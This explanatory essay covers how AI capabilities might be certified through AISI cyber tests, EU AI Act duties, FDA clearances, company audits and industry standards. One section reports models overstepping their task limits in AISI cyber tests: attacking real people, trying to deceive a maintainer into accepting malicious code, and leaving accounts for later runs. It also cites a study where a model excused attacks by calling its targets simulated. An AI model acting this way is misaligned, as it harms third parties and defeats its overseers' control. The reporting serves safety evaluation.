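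Those conditions were favourable to the models. The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security staff watching it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A configuration error also gave the models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to keep out of reach. The result therefore leaves open whether the models could beat a large, actively defended network, but nobody could now responsibly certify that they can't. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

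In April, AISI had been careful about scope. It said that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on the Cooling Tower range, but AISI pointed out that it had got stuck on the ordinary IT part, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A few failures are also weak evidence by themselves, since even ten in a row would be compatible with a success rate of 26%.

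A certificate for the April weights of Mythos Preview would have remained true when the newer version solved Cooling Tower. But both versions had the same name, so a certificate that gave only the name would have covered both. AISI concludes more generally that large jumps in ability do not always require a new release.

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of something has to argue that the model won't do it. Astra is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refuses more often. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of computer security jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past the model's refusals, not counting any other layer of protection. The same model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers riskier, so a certificate that it won't do something would have to state which kind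 of account it covers.

### When a test reveals something it was not designed to measure

In July 2026, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. Each model had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

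AISI was measuring skill at breaking into networks, but the incident concerned whether a model keeps to the limits of its task. The challenge's score depended only on whether a model obtained the data, so a report based on scores alone would have omitted the incident. AISI noticed it because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. An examiner who tests one capability should therefore keep and read the full record of what the model did, including actions that earn no points.

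Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but this is not a general rate of misconduct. One agent had left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, as the usual formulas for error rates assume they are. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI notes that the prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because the model did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

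*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated copies of the original challenge to test one possible defence of the model, that it thought the people were part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. The paper advises evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

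For the hospital, the most immediate risk is a product that can do more than write lists. If the model could also send messages or search the pharmacy's records, a test that graded only the finished lists would not show what else the model did to complete them.

### The European Union regulates the model and the purpose separately

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems with a risky purpose. The duties for models fall on the developer, whatever its customers do with the model. The developer must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties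 leads to certification of the model's capabilities.

The duties for "high-risk" systems depend on their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or controlling a safety component in a regulated product. Before sale, the provider has to show that the system meets requirements including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. That demonstration is much closer to a scoped claim. For many listed purposes, however, the provider makes the assessment itself. Certificates issued by outside bodies last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system.

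A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The term covers any change of intended purpose, and any change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose, legally becomes its provider and can take on responsibility for it. A hospital's integrator could not simply blame the model's developer if the list of drugs was wrong.

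Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Those duties cover only the modification. The rule is easy to apply and spares small firms from documenting a model they did not build, but computing power is a bad measure of how much behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, altered its behaviour on unrelated subjects. The rules for systems could still cover such a change if the product were high-risk.

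An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. Critics saw the delay as weakening protections that legislators had already agreed. Both have a point. A duty to meet a standard nobody has written would be hard to enforce, but until the high-risk duties apply, the EU has rules in force for the general-purpose model and none of those duties for the specific use a buyer cares about.

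### American regulators authorise a device for one use

The FDA comes closest to certifying a single capability. A company applies to sell a device for a stated intended use, such as flagging scans that a radiologist should read first, and must submit evidence for that use. The agency's decision does not cover anything else the software might do.

Foundation models have already gone through this process. In 2025, the FDA cleared software from Aidoc that uses a foundation model for medical images to flag possible rib fractures on CT scans. In early 2026, it cleared a broader Aidoc product for a list of urgent findings on abdominal scans. The FDA cleared these products for specific findings, even though one underlying model serves many of them. This is evidence that a regulator will accept a narrow claim about a shared model. It is weaker evidence for the hospital's case, because an image model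 that marks findings for a radiologist has far fewer possible outputs than a model that writes text, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

Under its 2020 guidance for products that combine a medical function with other functions, the agency generally reviews the other functions only to check whether they could impair the medical one. Developers should therefore separate the functions as far as possible in the design. As with partitioning in aviation, this works for a calendar and a dose calculator in separate programs, but not for two abilities that share weights.

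A clearance has no fixed expiry date, but the company needs a new clearance if it makes a major change to the intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company can ask the FDA to approve a change control plan in advance, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, how it will test each one and what the effects might be.

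For the hospital's product, such a plan could allow the company to replace the model with a newer version if the new one makes no dangerous error in a fresh test on 2,995 letters. The plan would work only if the company controlled when the switch happened. If the developer of a rented model updated it without notice, the product would fall outside its plan, perhaps without the company knowing.

### Audits of products and companies

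Brundage and colleagues argue instead that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A company may show auditors its best-controlled product while running a riskier version internally. It may change a filter or a tool after the audit without changing the weights. It may also protect its public service well but its stored weights poorly. And a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may become part of a system that splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps.

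Their proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means more access, more time and less reliance on what the company says.

| Level | What auditors examine | Time | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system, with limited internal information | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
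| 2 | One or more systems and some company practices | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3 | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Everything, including the hardware, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new ways of evading checks |

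Only Level 1 was achievable when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. They counted a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a research non-profit, among the first examples. A typical Level 1 conclusion would be that auditors with three weeks of access found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion covers one capability and includes the length of the auditors' access. But Brundage and colleagues warn that such conclusions soon go out of date. They also acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change in capability should trigger a new audit under their rule about material changes.

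AIUC-1 is a commercial standard for AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched it in 2025 and also arranges insurance for agents. A certificate covers a company's agent product and the controls around it, including security, reliability and data protection. It lasts for a year, and the holder must repeat technical tests every quarter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has since partnered with the AICPA, the US accountants' body behind the SOC 2 reports that many firms demand from their software suppliers. Insurance gives the certifier a reason to care whether the tests predict real losses, but earning money from certificates also gives it a reason to issue them. A hospital may not be able to tell from a pass across many controls how often an agent misreads a dose.

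The most recent scheme comes from the White House. Under a voluntary accord from September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them. A defender of the accord could say that auditors can use that month to learn how the companies work, and that six large developers have never before accepted outside auditors on a common timetable.

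How auditors are paid is the more serious worry. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, since an auditor may fear losing future work after a critical report. They want the field to move away from that arrangement, and at Level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. Some co-authors, including two from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, have a stake in the growth of auditing, but this recommendation would make the business harder for auditors.

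The table compares the schemes by what they cover, how long their findings remain valid and what invalidates them. By comparison, the FAA's letter for a reusable software component becomes invalid if the component is modified in any way.

| Scheme | Object | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's rating | One model in one subject | No fixed term | New evidence, or a new model that needs its own rating |
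| EU duties for general-purpose models | The model | As long as the developer supplies it | No certificate to end; a large modification gives the modifier duties too |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | A system for an intended purpose | Up to four or five years, where an outside body certifies | A substantial modification |
| FDA clearance | A device for an intended use | No fixed term | A significant change outside an approved plan |
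| AI Assurance Levels 1 and 2 | One or more systems, with more of the company at Level 2 | As long as the stated assumptions hold | A material change, which nobody has yet defined |
| AIUC-1 | An agent product and its controls | One year, with quarterly tests | Expiry, or failure to keep up the tests |
| White House accord | Apparently a company's internal controls | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Depends on the same standards |

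The case for auditing whole companies is strongest for "cannot" and "will not" claims, because an examiner who looked only at the public product would miss stolen weights or a secret version without safeguards. A claim about reading medication lists depends less on the rest of the company. If a hospital's product uses fixed weights and an examiner has tested it on the hospital's own letters, a riskier model elsewhere in the developer's company doesn't change how often the product gets a dose wrong. The hospital would still have to trust the developer about which weights the product uses. Brundage and colleagues propose that, from Level 2 upwards, auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive.
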